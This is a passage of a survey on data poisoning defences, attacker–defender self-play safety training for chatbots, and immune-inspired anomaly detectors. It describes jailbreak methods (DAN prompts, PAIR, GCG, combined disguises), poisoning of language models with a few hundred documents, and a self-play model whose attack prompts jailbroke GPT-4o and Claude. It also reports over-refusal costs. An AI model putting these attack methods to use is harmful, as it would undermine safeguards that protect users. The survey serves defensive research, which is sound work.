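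The result also depends on how heavily lost genuine data is penalised. In three of the four rows the fixed cut-off gives a more accurate model, and the random one can score higher only because it keeps more genuine data. The random cut-off still leads in two rows after recalculation, but if the penalty were 0.1 points instead of 0.2, it would tie with the fixed one on spam (82.6 each) and fall slightly behind on digits (97.4 against 97.5). This comparison is slightly unfair to the random cut-off, because a defender with the lower penalty would recompute her mix, but it shows that the difference between the two is small.

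Choosing a better filter made more difference. Switching from a plain distance filter to one based on PCA added about four points on both datasets. A third filter trains a model on the clean set and discards data the model fits badly. It made the attack's effect insignificant, but also removed 9 per cent of the genuine emails and 0.6 per cent of the genuine digits. The algorithm recommended a single fixed cut-off for this filter.

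Ou suggests that defenders estimate E and Γ by attacking their own models, which requires knowing what the attacker wants. Someone planting a backdoor doesn't care about overall accuracy, and the thesis doesn't model attackers whose goals are unknown. Ou and Samavi also acknowledge a second difficulty, which is that they estimated both curves from runs with fixed filters, then used them to design a random one.

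### Poison that looks normal

Distance filters rely on the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, a 2022 paper on robust training, notes that stronger attacks easily break this assumption. Koh and colleagues showed how attacks can do so against five kinds of filter.

A few added points can greatly change what some filters discard. One such filter discards any example that is far from its nearest neighbours, so the attacker places his points close together to make them one another's neighbours. For a support vector machine with two classes, he needs only two distinct locations. Other filters, such as the distance filter, hardly change when he adds a few points. Against these, he searches for the most damaging points that satisfy the filter's rule. Older attacks, designed without considering filters, all failed against the same five filters.

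The five included a filter that discards badly fitted points, the type that did best in the thesis. Koh and colleagues fitted their filters to the contaminated data, so the poison could influence which points were discarded, whereas Ou's defender fitted hers to data that the attacker had never touched. Ou's attacker could still place his points as harmfully as that filter allowed, so the comparison suggests that a small trusted dataset helps more than a random cut-off. The attacker in the 2018 experiments was also unusually well informed, since he knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure.

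Randomising doesn't help against some attacks. A filter called Curie groups the data into clusters and flags points whose labels differ from their neighbours'. If the attacker's points form a cluster of their own, no cut-off separates them from genuine data. Ou explains this but tests Curie only against a weaker attack that doesn't form such clusters.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Filtering doesn't help if the attacker can alter every training example. In *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who slightly changes each batch of training images so that the finished network will do badly on clean images. The defender, who wants the network to do well on them, can change the training images again before the network learns from them.

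Chen and colleagues think an equilibrium of this game is usually too complicated to compute, because each player has infinitely many possible changes at every step and the players may not know which images come next. They therefore treat each training step as a separate game and borrow level-k reasoning, a behavioural-economics model of how people think about their opponents. A level-0 player does nothing, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Each extra level uses a higher-order gradient, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the level.

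Let U be the rise in the network's loss on a clean validation set after the next training step. The level-1 attacker moves an image x a distance ε in the direction that raises U fastest, and the level-1 defender moves what she receives the same distance in the direction that lowers it fastest:

x′ = x + ε · ∇U(x) / ‖∇U(x)‖

x″ = x′ − ε · ∇U(x′) / ‖∇U(x′)‖

These are some of the resulting accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

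| | No defence | Level-1 defence | Level-4 defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.8% | 71.1% | 75.4% |
| Level-1 attack | 17.1% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| Level-4 attack | 12.8% | 48.6% | 55.3% |

Against the level-1 attack, the defender gains 38 points from the first level of reasoning and only one more from the next three combined. Against the level-4 attack, those three levels add almost seven points.

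However, the defender needs 5,000 clean labelled images to compute U, and she could train on those alone. A network trained that way, with standard data augmentation, reached 51.8 per cent accuracy. Against the level-4 attack, the level-1 defender in the table would have done better to discard all the poisoned images. The defence worked best when Chen and colleagues combined it with augmentation and training on the clean images, reaching 56.7 per cent against the level-1 attack and 54.5 against level 4. Using the poisoned images as well as the clean ones therefore added about three to five points.

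### Whether to attack, whether to defend

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, use a much smaller game in which the only choices are whether to attack and whether to defend. They apply it to vehicles that learn to recognise false safety messages. In federated learning, each vehicle trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model, so a compromised vehicle can spread the effects of its poisoned data to the others.

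Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker if the system is undefended and 4 if it is defended, and costs the defender the same amount. Attacking costs 6 and defending costs 2. These are the payoffs, with the defender's first:

| | Attack | Don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −6, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Don't defend | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the defender defends, the attacker stays away. She then has no reason to pay for a defence, so she drops it, he attacks, and she puts it back. No pair of fixed choices is stable. Let d be the probability that she defends and a the probability that he attacks. Each must leave the other indifferent:

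−2d + 4(1 − d) = 0, so d = 2/3

−6a − 2(1 − a) = −10a, so a = 1/3

The defender defends two times in three and the attacker attacks one time in three. He earns nothing on average, and she loses 3.33.

The defender can do better by moving first. If she always defends and lets the attacker see it, he stays away and she loses only 2, from the defence itself. If she instead announces that she will defend slightly more than two-thirds of the time, he still stays away and her average loss falls to about 1.33. Disclosure could never help the defender in the zero-sum ImageNet game, but it helps here because an attack on a defended system leaves both sides worse off.

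These answers are sensitive to the attacker's costs, which the defender would have to guess. Suppose attacking costs 5, but the defender thinks it costs 6 and so defends two times in three. The attacker then gains 1 on average from attacking, so he attacks every time and her loss rises to 7.33. If attacking costs 3, he attacks even if she always defends. Sagduyu and colleagues map the equilibria over a range of possible costs but don't estimate the actual costs.

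The experiments test the attack and defence on a public dataset of simulated vehicle messages. The attacker takes a tenth of the harmless messages and replaces their most informative values with extreme ones typical of malicious messages, but leaves the label "benign" in place, so the network learns to accept those values. The defender scores each benign-labelled message on five signs of tampering, such as its distance from other benign messages and the number of near-copies, then relabels the most suspicious as malicious and may delete others. The attack succeeded more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew, but its success rate stayed low when the defence was used. Accuracy on unaltered messages barely changed with or without the defence.

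However, the attack was fixed: it writes the same values into every message, which is why counting near-copies helps. An attacker who knew this could vary the values. The game can't represent such a change because its players choose only whether to attack or defend. If a better attack raised the attacker's reward against a defended system from 4 to 7, he would attack every time, and the defender would still defend but lose 9. The open defence, under which she lost 2, would no longer deter attacks.

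### Small amounts of poison in large models

Attackers of large language models may need to poison a far smaller share of the training data than they do in these games. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A filter that discards a fixed percentage of the data would therefore lose more clean data as the training set grows, even though the number of poisoned documents stays about the same. Discarding 5 per cent of the largest training set, which had 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), would remove 13 billion tokens to try to catch 250 documents.

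*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poison in the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, could survive all 11 data-level defences tested. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on the poisoned share, so the result doesn't show that a few such examples would be enough. None of the 11 defences came from a game model, but Ou's game needs a filter that reduces the damage when made stricter, and none of the 11 did so reliably.

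Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the model after training as well as filtering its data, although their audits detected the attack only some of the time. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes other defences used after training, which inspect the model or try to remove the harmful behaviour. Many of them also need a small set of clean data.

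## Do attacker–defender games make language models safer?

Safety training for a chatbot usually starts from a collection of harmful prompts that the model learns to refuse, but a new jailbreak may look nothing like them. Several teams have therefore borrowed the idea behind adversarial training and added a simulated attacker to the training loop. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so the attacker in these games is itself a language model.

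### One round of the game

The teams train with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes slightly more likely to produce whatever scored well. A typical round goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a short request, such as one for a program that deletes government files, and rewrites it to hide the harmful purpose.
2. The defender answers the rewritten prompt.
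3. A third model, the judge, assesses the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning moves the attacker towards prompts that worked and the defender towards answers that were safe.
5. The next round begins with the updated attacker and defender.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles and give it different instructions for each. They call the method Self-RedTeam and first released it in June 2025. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, because a defender that met only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmlessness of its answer and another for refusing or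 answering correctly. If both amounts are 1, its rewards are:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the defender's rewards with the signs reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also loses reward if its rewriting turns a harmful request into one the judge considers harmless, or the other way round.

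*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as two separate models. The attacker writes two versions of each request, the defender answers each version twice, and a judge picks the better of two candidates instead of scoring them. The players' goals are not exact opposites. The defender should respond to harmful requests by steering the user towards safe related information and should comply with harmless ones, while the attacker's goal is to make it comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones.

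Paulus and colleagues chose these goals because a zero-sum attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. This objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker scores 0 when a harmful prompt produces gibberish, which is better than its score for a refusal, but −2 when a harmless prompt does.

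Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, return to a single model and a zero-sum reward in a method called Safety Self-Play. The judge rates each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The attacker's reward is (rating − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − rating)/4. What is new is a memory. Whenever either role earns less than 0.5, the case goes into a pool, and training returns to it until the model handles it well. The pool ranks its cases by

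(1 − latest reward) + √2 · √(ln N / (n + 1))

where N is the number of cases in the pool and n is how often training has replayed this one. In a pool of 80, a complete failure (reward 0) with nine replays scores 1.94. A milder failure (reward 0.25) that training has never replayed scores 3.71, so it goes first. Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so nothing in the reward stops the defender from refusing everything.

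### Results against attackers from outside

The three teams trained open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all three used Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates on that model before and after training. Paulus and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam, using weights its inventors supplied.

| Attack | Self-RedTeam, inventors' test | Self-RedTeam, re-test | AdvGame | Safety Self-Play |
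|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench list | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 31.6% → 4.7% | not tested |
| WildJailbreak list | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 69.6% → 8.5% | not tested |
| DAN prompts | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 92.4% → 1.3% |
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 45.0% → 37.2% | 45.0% → 7.2% | 80.4% → 2.4% |
| GCG | not tested | 61.6% → 23.4% | 61.6% → 25.3% | 85.2% → 1.7% |

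HarmBench and WildJailbreak supply fixed lists of disguised requests, and DAN prompts are instructions to play a character without rules. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies. GCG uses the target's gradients to find a string of odd-looking text that makes the target comply. Training used none of these attacks, although Self-RedTeam and AdvGame took their starting requests from a different part of WildJailbreak.

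Only the two middle columns are directly comparable. Before any extra training, PAIR broke the same model 30.5, 45.0 or 80.4 per cent of the time, depending on who ran the test. The teams used different judges and partly different requests, and Wang and colleagues count any rating of 3 or higher as a successful attack. They also don't state whether they reran the attacks on the trained model or reused prompts prepared on the original one, which would make a large difference for PAIR and GCG.

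The re-test confirms Self-RedTeam's gains on the HarmBench and WildJailbreak lists, but finds a smaller gain against PAIR and none on DAN prompts. The testers were outsiders but not disinterested, since they were presenting a competing method. Wang and colleagues do not compare Safety Self-Play with either of the other two methods.

Liu and colleagues also tried X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. It succeeded on 44 of 50 requests before Self-RedTeam training and on 40 afterwards. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, and very little of its protection carried over to conversations.

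The attacks used on these three defences, PAIR, GCG and X-Teaming, adjust to a target's replies or gradients. But unlike the attacks Nasr and colleagues used in the 2025 re-test, they were not designed with knowledge of the defences they were used against. The low percentages in the table may therefore make the models look safer than they are.

### The cost in usefulness

Self-RedTeam did little to reduce the Qwen models' helpfulness. The 7-billion-parameter version won 34.9 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, up from 33.4 per cent. It answered 97.9 per cent of harmless prompts that look suspicious, down from 99.2 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B's results fell more, from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent on AlpacaEval and from 98.4 to 93.6 per cent on suspicious-looking prompts. LLM-LAT, a rival method that Liu and colleagues tested, reduced harmful answers almost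 to zero, but the same Llama model then answered only 0.4 per cent of the harmless questions in another test.

When Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama model with the public Self-RedTeam code, its AlpacaEval score dropped from 29.9 to 13.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues had seen a fall to 17.7 when they left out the extra ordinary conversations meant to preserve helpfulness. The difference may come from how Paulus and colleagues, a rival team, set up the training, so their result is weak evidence against the method.

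AdvGame kept or improved most scores for general ability. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama from 33.6 to 41.0. But after training, both models answered fewer harmless prompts that look suspicious. Qwen fell from 100 to 94.4 per cent and Llama from 98.8 to 69.9. Paulus and colleagues call this drop slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama.

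Safety Self-Play lowered the models' scores on almost every measure of ability. Qwen fell from 79.5 to 72.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Llama fell from 84.5 to 75.3 per cent on school mathematics problems. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3 per cent of safe questions, though four other defences refused more. Because the training never rewarded helpful answers, readers most need to know how many refusals it added, but this can't be calculated because Wang and colleagues don't report the undefended model's rate.

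### How much comes from the moving attacker?

A model can also become safer through extra training on harmful prompts without any game. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues trained a defender on fixed attacks only. With the supplementary conversations included in both cases, these are the attack success rates:

| Model and test | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
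| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 7B, DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen 14B, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 14B, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 14B, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Training against an attacker that changed during training helped on WildJailbreak, which was also the source of the training requests, but made almost no difference elsewhere. It helped much more when the supplementary conversations were left out. In that case, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.8 per cent on WildJailbreak and 7.6 per cent on HarmBench after self-play, compared with 59.4 and 13.2 per cent after training on fixed attacks (lower is safer). However, its AlpacaEval score fell to 20.7, so users would have received worse answers.

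Paulus and colleagues ran a similar comparison for AdvGame on Qwen 7B, changing one part of the method at a time:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Complete method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker never learns to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging over recent weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

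In the third row, the attacker still rewrites every request but learns only to use the right format. The success rate on WildJailbreak still falls by 53 points, compared with 61 for the complete method. Letting the attacker learn more than the format halves the remaining success rate, which is a useful gain. But the way the judge compares answers matters more, and so does generating the training text from a running average of the models' recent weights, an engineering technique that keeps training stable and is unrelated to game theory.

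A finding by Liu and colleagues suggests why a learning opponent might help. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its prompts. In self-play, where the defender kept learning to block whatever worked, no tactic appeared in more than 30 per cent of prompts, so the defender met a wider range of attacks.

### One model or two

Paulus and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender. Training for one role can interfere with training for the other, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful tasks may also refuse to write attacks. They encountered the second problem with Llama and had to use a version without its safety training as the attacker. They also argue that a model is unsafe as a defender if it can be prompted to write harmful attacks.

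Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their own system. When they split the attacker and defender roles between two Qwen models, GCG succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time and PAIR 6.9 per cent, compared with 1.7 and 2.4 per cent when one model played both roles. Using a single model worked better for all four models they tried. This is the more direct experiment, because Paulus and colleagues never separated the weights while keeping everything else the same. The variant Paulus and colleagues tested that is closest to Self-RedTeam also changes the players' goals. It lets through 14.9 per cent of attacks on HarmBench and 22.3 per cent on WildJailbreak, against 16.8 and 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam, but these figures don't show which change was responsible.

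Wang and colleagues' experiment does not refute the third objection, and another of their results supports it. They used the Qwen model they had trained by self-play to write attack prompts, then tried these on other companies' models. The attacks succeeded for 59.0 per cent of the requests on GPT-4o and 31.5 per cent on Claude 3.5. The model that wrote these jailbreaks has the same weights as the one they present as a safer assistant. Testing whether an assistant gives out dangerous information won't reveal how dangerous it is as an attacker of other systems.

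### What the equilibrium theorem promises

Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a plain refusal. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt y₀ still produces an unsafe answer. An attacker could send y₀ every time and hold the defender to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But a defender who refuses everything always gets 0 or more. Writing V for the defender's average reward:

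V(equilibrium attacker, equilibrium defender) ≤ −1 < 0 ≤ V(equilibrium attacker, refuse everything)

The defender would do better by always refusing, so the pair was not an equilibrium. The argument is sound but depends on several conditions that training may not meet.

- **Training has to converge.** Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee reaching one. In training, their defender's answers were harmless nearly 100 per cent of the time, which they take as a sign of approaching it. A weak attacker would produce the same figure. In Safety Self-Play without the memory pool, the two rewards swung up and down around 0.5 with no lasting improvement, much like the cycles that Balcan and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

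- **The attacker has to be able to send any prompt.** Self-RedTeam penalises its attacker for straying far from the original model's way of writing. It also penalises a harmful prompt that the judge mistakes for a harmless one, which discourages the best disguises. Liu and colleagues accept that the guarantee covers only attackers who obey such constraints.

- **The judge has to be right.** In the theorem, "safe" means that the judge calls the answer safe.

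- **The defender has to give one fixed answer to each prompt.** Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The proof then shows only that the average reward for each prompt isn't negative. If a safe, helpful answer earns 1 and an unsafe one −1, the defender could be unsafe half the time on a prompt that the attacker doesn't currently use.

The reward used in training also differs from the one in the proof. When the terms of the training reward are equal in size, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless earns 0, the same as a refusal, so the reward does not favour refusing.

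The experiments don't establish any of these conditions. A model that still gives harmful answers to 48.9 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts is not the defender the theorem describes. Paulus and colleagues prove that their own game has exactly one equilibrium if a model can choose its response to each prompt independently, but they don't claim this equilibrium is safe.

### When the judge is wrong

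In a zero-sum game, self-play tends to hide the judge's mistakes when it takes harmful answers for safe ones, and magnify its mistakes when it takes safe answers for harmful ones. If the judge passes a harmful answer, the defender gains and the attacker loses, so the attacker drops that line of attack and the defender never learns to resist it. If the judge flags a safe answer, the attacker gains by provoking more such mistakes, and the defender becomes needlessly cautious.

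In AdvGame's experiments, when a judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, both players' rewards looked better during training, but three times as many HarmBench attacks succeeded against the finished model. Paulus and colleagues suspect the models had learned to exploit the scoring, though they caution that different judges produced the two sets of rewards.

To check whether the defender had just learned to give answers that one classifier rates as safe, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, then tested it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained model on eight of 11 measures. They also saw improvements when they used separate judges for the PAIR and X-Teaming attacks. The defender had evidently learned more than how to satisfy one classifier, although two classifiers may make the same mistakes.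 Wang and colleagues used the same rating scheme for training and testing, so their very low attack success rates have not been checked with a separate judge.

How often judges err depends on the model and the question. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three language models with human raters on whether an answer would help somebody achieve a harmful goal. GPT-4.1's ratings matched the humans' 89 per cent of the time, with 12 per cent false positives and 9 per cent false negatives. GPT-3.5's matched 78 per cent of the time, and Llama-3-70B's matched 47 per cent, partly because it refused to rate nearly half the cases.

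Suppose a judge with GPT-4.1's error rates reads 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful. It would flag about 18 of those and 118 of the harmless ones, so the attack success rate would appear to be 13.6 per cent when it is actually 2 per cent. Plain refusals are easier to recognise than the answers in that comparison, so the error in practice is probably smaller. But differences of one or two percentage points between defences mean little unless people have checked the judge on the same kind of answers.

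### Attackers who combine disguises

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why jailbreaks keep appearing no matter how much effort goes into blocking them. In their game, the attacker has a harmful intent and a list of skills for disguising it, such as metaphor, poetry, role-play or a little-used language, and can combine k of these skills in one prompt. The defender divides a limited amount of effort c among all pairs of intent and disguise. In the basic version, putting effort r into a pair blocks it with probability r, up to a maximum of 1, and has no effect on other pairs. The attacker always uses the disguise that the defender covers least.

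If there are M possible disguises, the defender can't do better than spread the whole budget evenly over all disguises of the most common intent. The attacker's success rate is then

1 − (c / M) × (share of the most common intent)

With ten skills, ten equally common intents and a budget of 5, the attacker succeeds 95 per cent of the time if each prompt uses one skill, which gives ten possible disguises. Two skills per prompt give 45 disguises and a success rate of 98.9 per cent, and three give 120 disguises and a rate of 99.6 per cent. The number of combinations grows much faster than any realistic budget.

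This result depends heavily on the assumption that blocking one disguise teaches the defender nothing about the others. A model that recognises harmful requests in poems and in metaphors would probably catch some metaphorical poems too. Wu and colleagues analyse a second version in which some protection carries over and answers become less useful as the attacker combines more disguises, because a recipe hidden in an allegory is hard to follow. In this version, the attacker does best with a limited number of skills.

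They tested this on 2023 and 2024 models protected by a filter that reads both prompt and answer. Their attacker first tries each skill, or way of disguising a request, five times to find weak points, then concentrates on those. Against GPT-3.5, the share of attempts that passed the filter and got a helpful answer was 20 per cent with two skills to choose from, 31 per cent with five and 45 per cent with ten. More skills clearly helped, but combining two in each prompt raised the share only to 50 per cent, which fits the version with carry-over better than the basic one. Against GPT-4, their attack with single skills succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the best of four older attacks. Against Vicuna, an older open model, the older attack PAIR did slightly better than theirs.

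Their proposed defence is to mislead the attacker. The defender pretends to have a weak point by accepting a disguised request and returning harmless, uninformative text that could pass for an ordinary chatbot error. The attacker concludes that this disguise works and uses it for everything. The defender now has to guard only one disguise per intent, and the attacker's success rate falls to

1 − (combined share of the c most common intents)

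In the example, the budget is 5, so that is 1 − 5 × 0.1, or 50 per cent, however many skills he can combine. With a budget of 10, it would be zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that no other way of allocating the budget does better in this game, but the proof assumes an attacker who trusts the answers he receives. The simplified payoff counts every accepted request as a full success, so he cannot tell when an answer is useless. A real attacker who asked for a working program could run it to check. He would also be more suspicious if he knew about the decoys, and under Kerckhoffs' principle the defender has to assume that he does.

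In their experiments, the deception substantially reduced the success of their own attack on every model tested. That attack searches for weak points but doesn't account for the possibility that some are fake. An attacker who rated how useful each answer was while probing, and ignored disguises that produced only empty answers, would be a much harder test.

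## How do immune-inspired detectors work, and how well do they find anomalies?

A game model needs a list of the attacker's options, and an attack missing from the list can undo the model's guarantees. Immune-inspired detectors don't need this list because they learn what normal data look like and flag whatever differs, an approach called anomaly detection. Methods that learn only from normal examples are called one-class methods. Statistics and machine learning already have many of these, so to be useful, an immune-inspired detector has to find more anomalies than they do or offer something they lack.

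### From cells to algorithms

The immune system has to attack foreign matter (non-self) without attacking the body's own tissue (self). White blood cells called T cells and B cells carry receptors, which the body assembles from randomly chosen gene segments. Some of these receptors fit germs the body has never met, but others fit its own tissue. T cells mature in an organ called the thymus, where most of those that bind strongly to self die. B cells that bind to a germ multiply, their copies mutate, and the copies that bind best multiply again.

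Negative selection copies a process in the thymus. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced it in 1994 to detect changes in files, such as virus infections. According to Clever Algorithms' *Negative Selection Algorithm*, researchers then used it to monitor running Unix programs and network connections.

Clonal selection algorithms imitate B cells. Suppose the target is 10110110 and the best candidate so far is 10100010, which matches it in six of eight positions. The algorithm makes eight copies of the candidate and flips one random digit in each. Each flip has a one in four chance of correcting an error, so there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one copy now matches in seven positions. That copy becomes the parent of the next eight. This process, called affinity maturation, needs a target, so it can improve a detector for a known attack but can't by itself identify something new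 as an attack.

A third algorithm is modelled on dendritic cells, which sample the body's tissues and signal to T cells whether to respond. It draws on the immunologist Polly Matzinger's danger theory, which holds that the immune system reacts more to signs of damage than to foreignness.

### Negative selection on four-digit strings

Let the normal data be 0000 and 0001. A detector is also a string of four binary digits, and it matches another string if the two agree in three adjacent positions, which means either the first three or the last three. The algorithm makes detectors at random and discards every one that matches a normal string. Of the 16 possible detectors, it discards four:

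- 0000 and 0001, which begin with 000, as both normal strings do;
- 1000, which ends in 000, like the first normal string;
- 1001, which ends in 001, like the second.

The algorithm keeps the other 12. Each catches at least the string identical to itself, so a full set catches 12 of the 14 abnormal strings. It misses 1000 and 1001 because the algorithm has discarded every detector that could catch them. A detector for 1000 would have to begin with 100 or end in 000, so it could only be 1000, 1001 or 0000. A detector for 1001 would have to begin with 100 or end in 001, so it could only be 1000, 1001 or 0001.

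Abnormal strings that no permitted detector can match are called holes. *Artificial Immune Systems in Local and Network Cybersecurity* (Widuliński, 2023) uses the word more loosely for any region the detectors leave uncovered. The two kinds of gap need different remedies. A defender who has made only six of the 12 detectors can fill some gaps by making more, but no detector she adds under the same matching rule will catch the hole 1000. An attacker who knows the rule and the normal data can work out the holes without seeing any detectors, so keeping the detectors secret or drawing a fresh set doesn't protect the defender.

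Changing the matching rule can help. A chunk detector specifies three adjacent digits and accepts either digit in the remaining position, marked by a star. The chunk 100* matches neither normal string and catches both 1000 and 1001. But chunks can also leave holes. If the normal strings were 0000 and 1001, no chunk could catch 0001, because its first three digits match those of 0000 and its last three match those of 1001.

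Some holes are useful. If 1000 is a normal string that was missing from the training data, the hole prevents a false alarm. Without any holes, the detectors would flag every string missing from the training data, including harmless ones. The matching rule therefore has to leave holes where unseen normal data lie and nowhere else, and matching on three adjacent digits is a crude way to do that.

### A thousand detectors in twenty hours

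For longer strings nobody can list every detector, so the defender has to know how many to make. Forrest and colleagues gave an approximate formula. For strings of length l, written in an alphabet of m symbols, the chance that a random detector matches a random string in r adjacent positions is about

P = m^(−r) × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

In the example, l is 4, m is 2 and r is 3, so P is ⅛ × 1.5 = 3/16, which is exactly right, since each string matches three of the 16 detectors. To miss no more than a share F of abnormal strings, the defender needs about

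N = −ln(F) / P

detectors. A small r makes each detector match many strings, so she needs few of them, but most candidates also match something normal and get thrown away. A large r lets most candidates survive, but she needs an enormous number.

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), Kim and Bentley tested whether any value of r works on network traffic. They described each connection by 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets, and divided the values of each field into up to ten groups. They used 154 normal connections of one type to make detectors and kept another 38 for testing. With r = 4, the formula predicted that 955 attempts would yield the 535 detectors needed to catch 80 per cent of anomalies, but the program had not found a single detector after a day. With r = 9, making each detector took about 72 seconds, so they made 1,000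 in about 20 hours.

Those 1,000 detectors flagged between 14.1 and 15.9 per cent of the connections in four sets recorded during simulated intrusions, and 2.3 per cent of a set of random strings. They also flagged 12.6 per cent of the normal connections held back for testing. There were only 38 of these normal connections, so flagging one more or one fewer would change the rate by 2.6 percentage points. The detectors therefore barely distinguished intrusions from ordinary traffic, if at all. Kim and Bentley suspected that patterns in the normal and intrusion sets overlapped, which would have made the task harder for any method.

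The study is best known for its forecast that catching 80 per cent would take 643,775,165 detectors and about 1,429 years on the same computer. This forecast is less reliable than the study's measurements. Putting r = 9 into the formula gives about 71 million detectors and 160 years, so the published figure may contain an error. The formula also fits the data badly. It implies that 1,000 detectors should catch about 0.002 per cent of random strings, a thousandth of what they did catch, and at r = 4 it predicted far better results than the experiment achieved. The experiment does show that the method was slow and inaccurate on a sample of traffic lasting 15 to 20 minutes.

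Kim and Bentley also objected to rules that require adjacent matches. Signs of an intrusion often lie in a combination of fields, and such a rule can only detect a combination if its fields are next to each other. They concluded that negative selection should filter out bad detectors and that another method should generate good ones. Their follow-up, *Towards an Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection*, used clonal selection to generate them.

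### One sphere in 41 dimensions

Later versions of negative selection replaced strings with numbers. Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, scaled so that every value lies between 0 and 1, and each detector is a sphere in that space. The best-known version, Ji and Dasgupta's V-detector, picks a random point outside its existing spheres and away from the normal data, then creates the largest sphere centred on that point that stays outside the safety margin around every normal point. It stops when enough random test points in a row fall inside existing spheres.

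Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, compared V-detector with three simpler ideas on KDD Cup 1999, a public collection of simulated network connections with 41 measurements each. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the normal data and lets a chosen fraction fall outside. A Parzen window places a small bump of probability on every normal example and flags points where the bumps add up to very little. Positive selection flags anything further than a set distance from every normal example. These are the averages over 20 samples, with V-detector at its best setting:

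| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| V-detector | 2.66% | 0.00% |
| One-class SVM (0.5% allowed outside) | 99.78% | 0.05% |
| Parzen window | 99.93% | 0.00% |
| Positive selection (distance 0.1) | 99.99% | 0.00% |

V-detector stopped after making an average of 1.4 spheres, probably because of the geometry of the data. In a 41-dimensional unit cube, two random points are typically √(41/6) = 2.6 apart, but a random point is typically √(41/3) = 3.7 from any given corner. Network records contain many zeros, so they tend to lie near a corner. A sphere around a random point can therefore grow until it nearly reaches the normal data. By then it contains almost every other random point, so the estimated coverage reaches 99 per cent and V-detector stops. But attack records also contain many zeros, so they lie near the same corners, outside the sphere.

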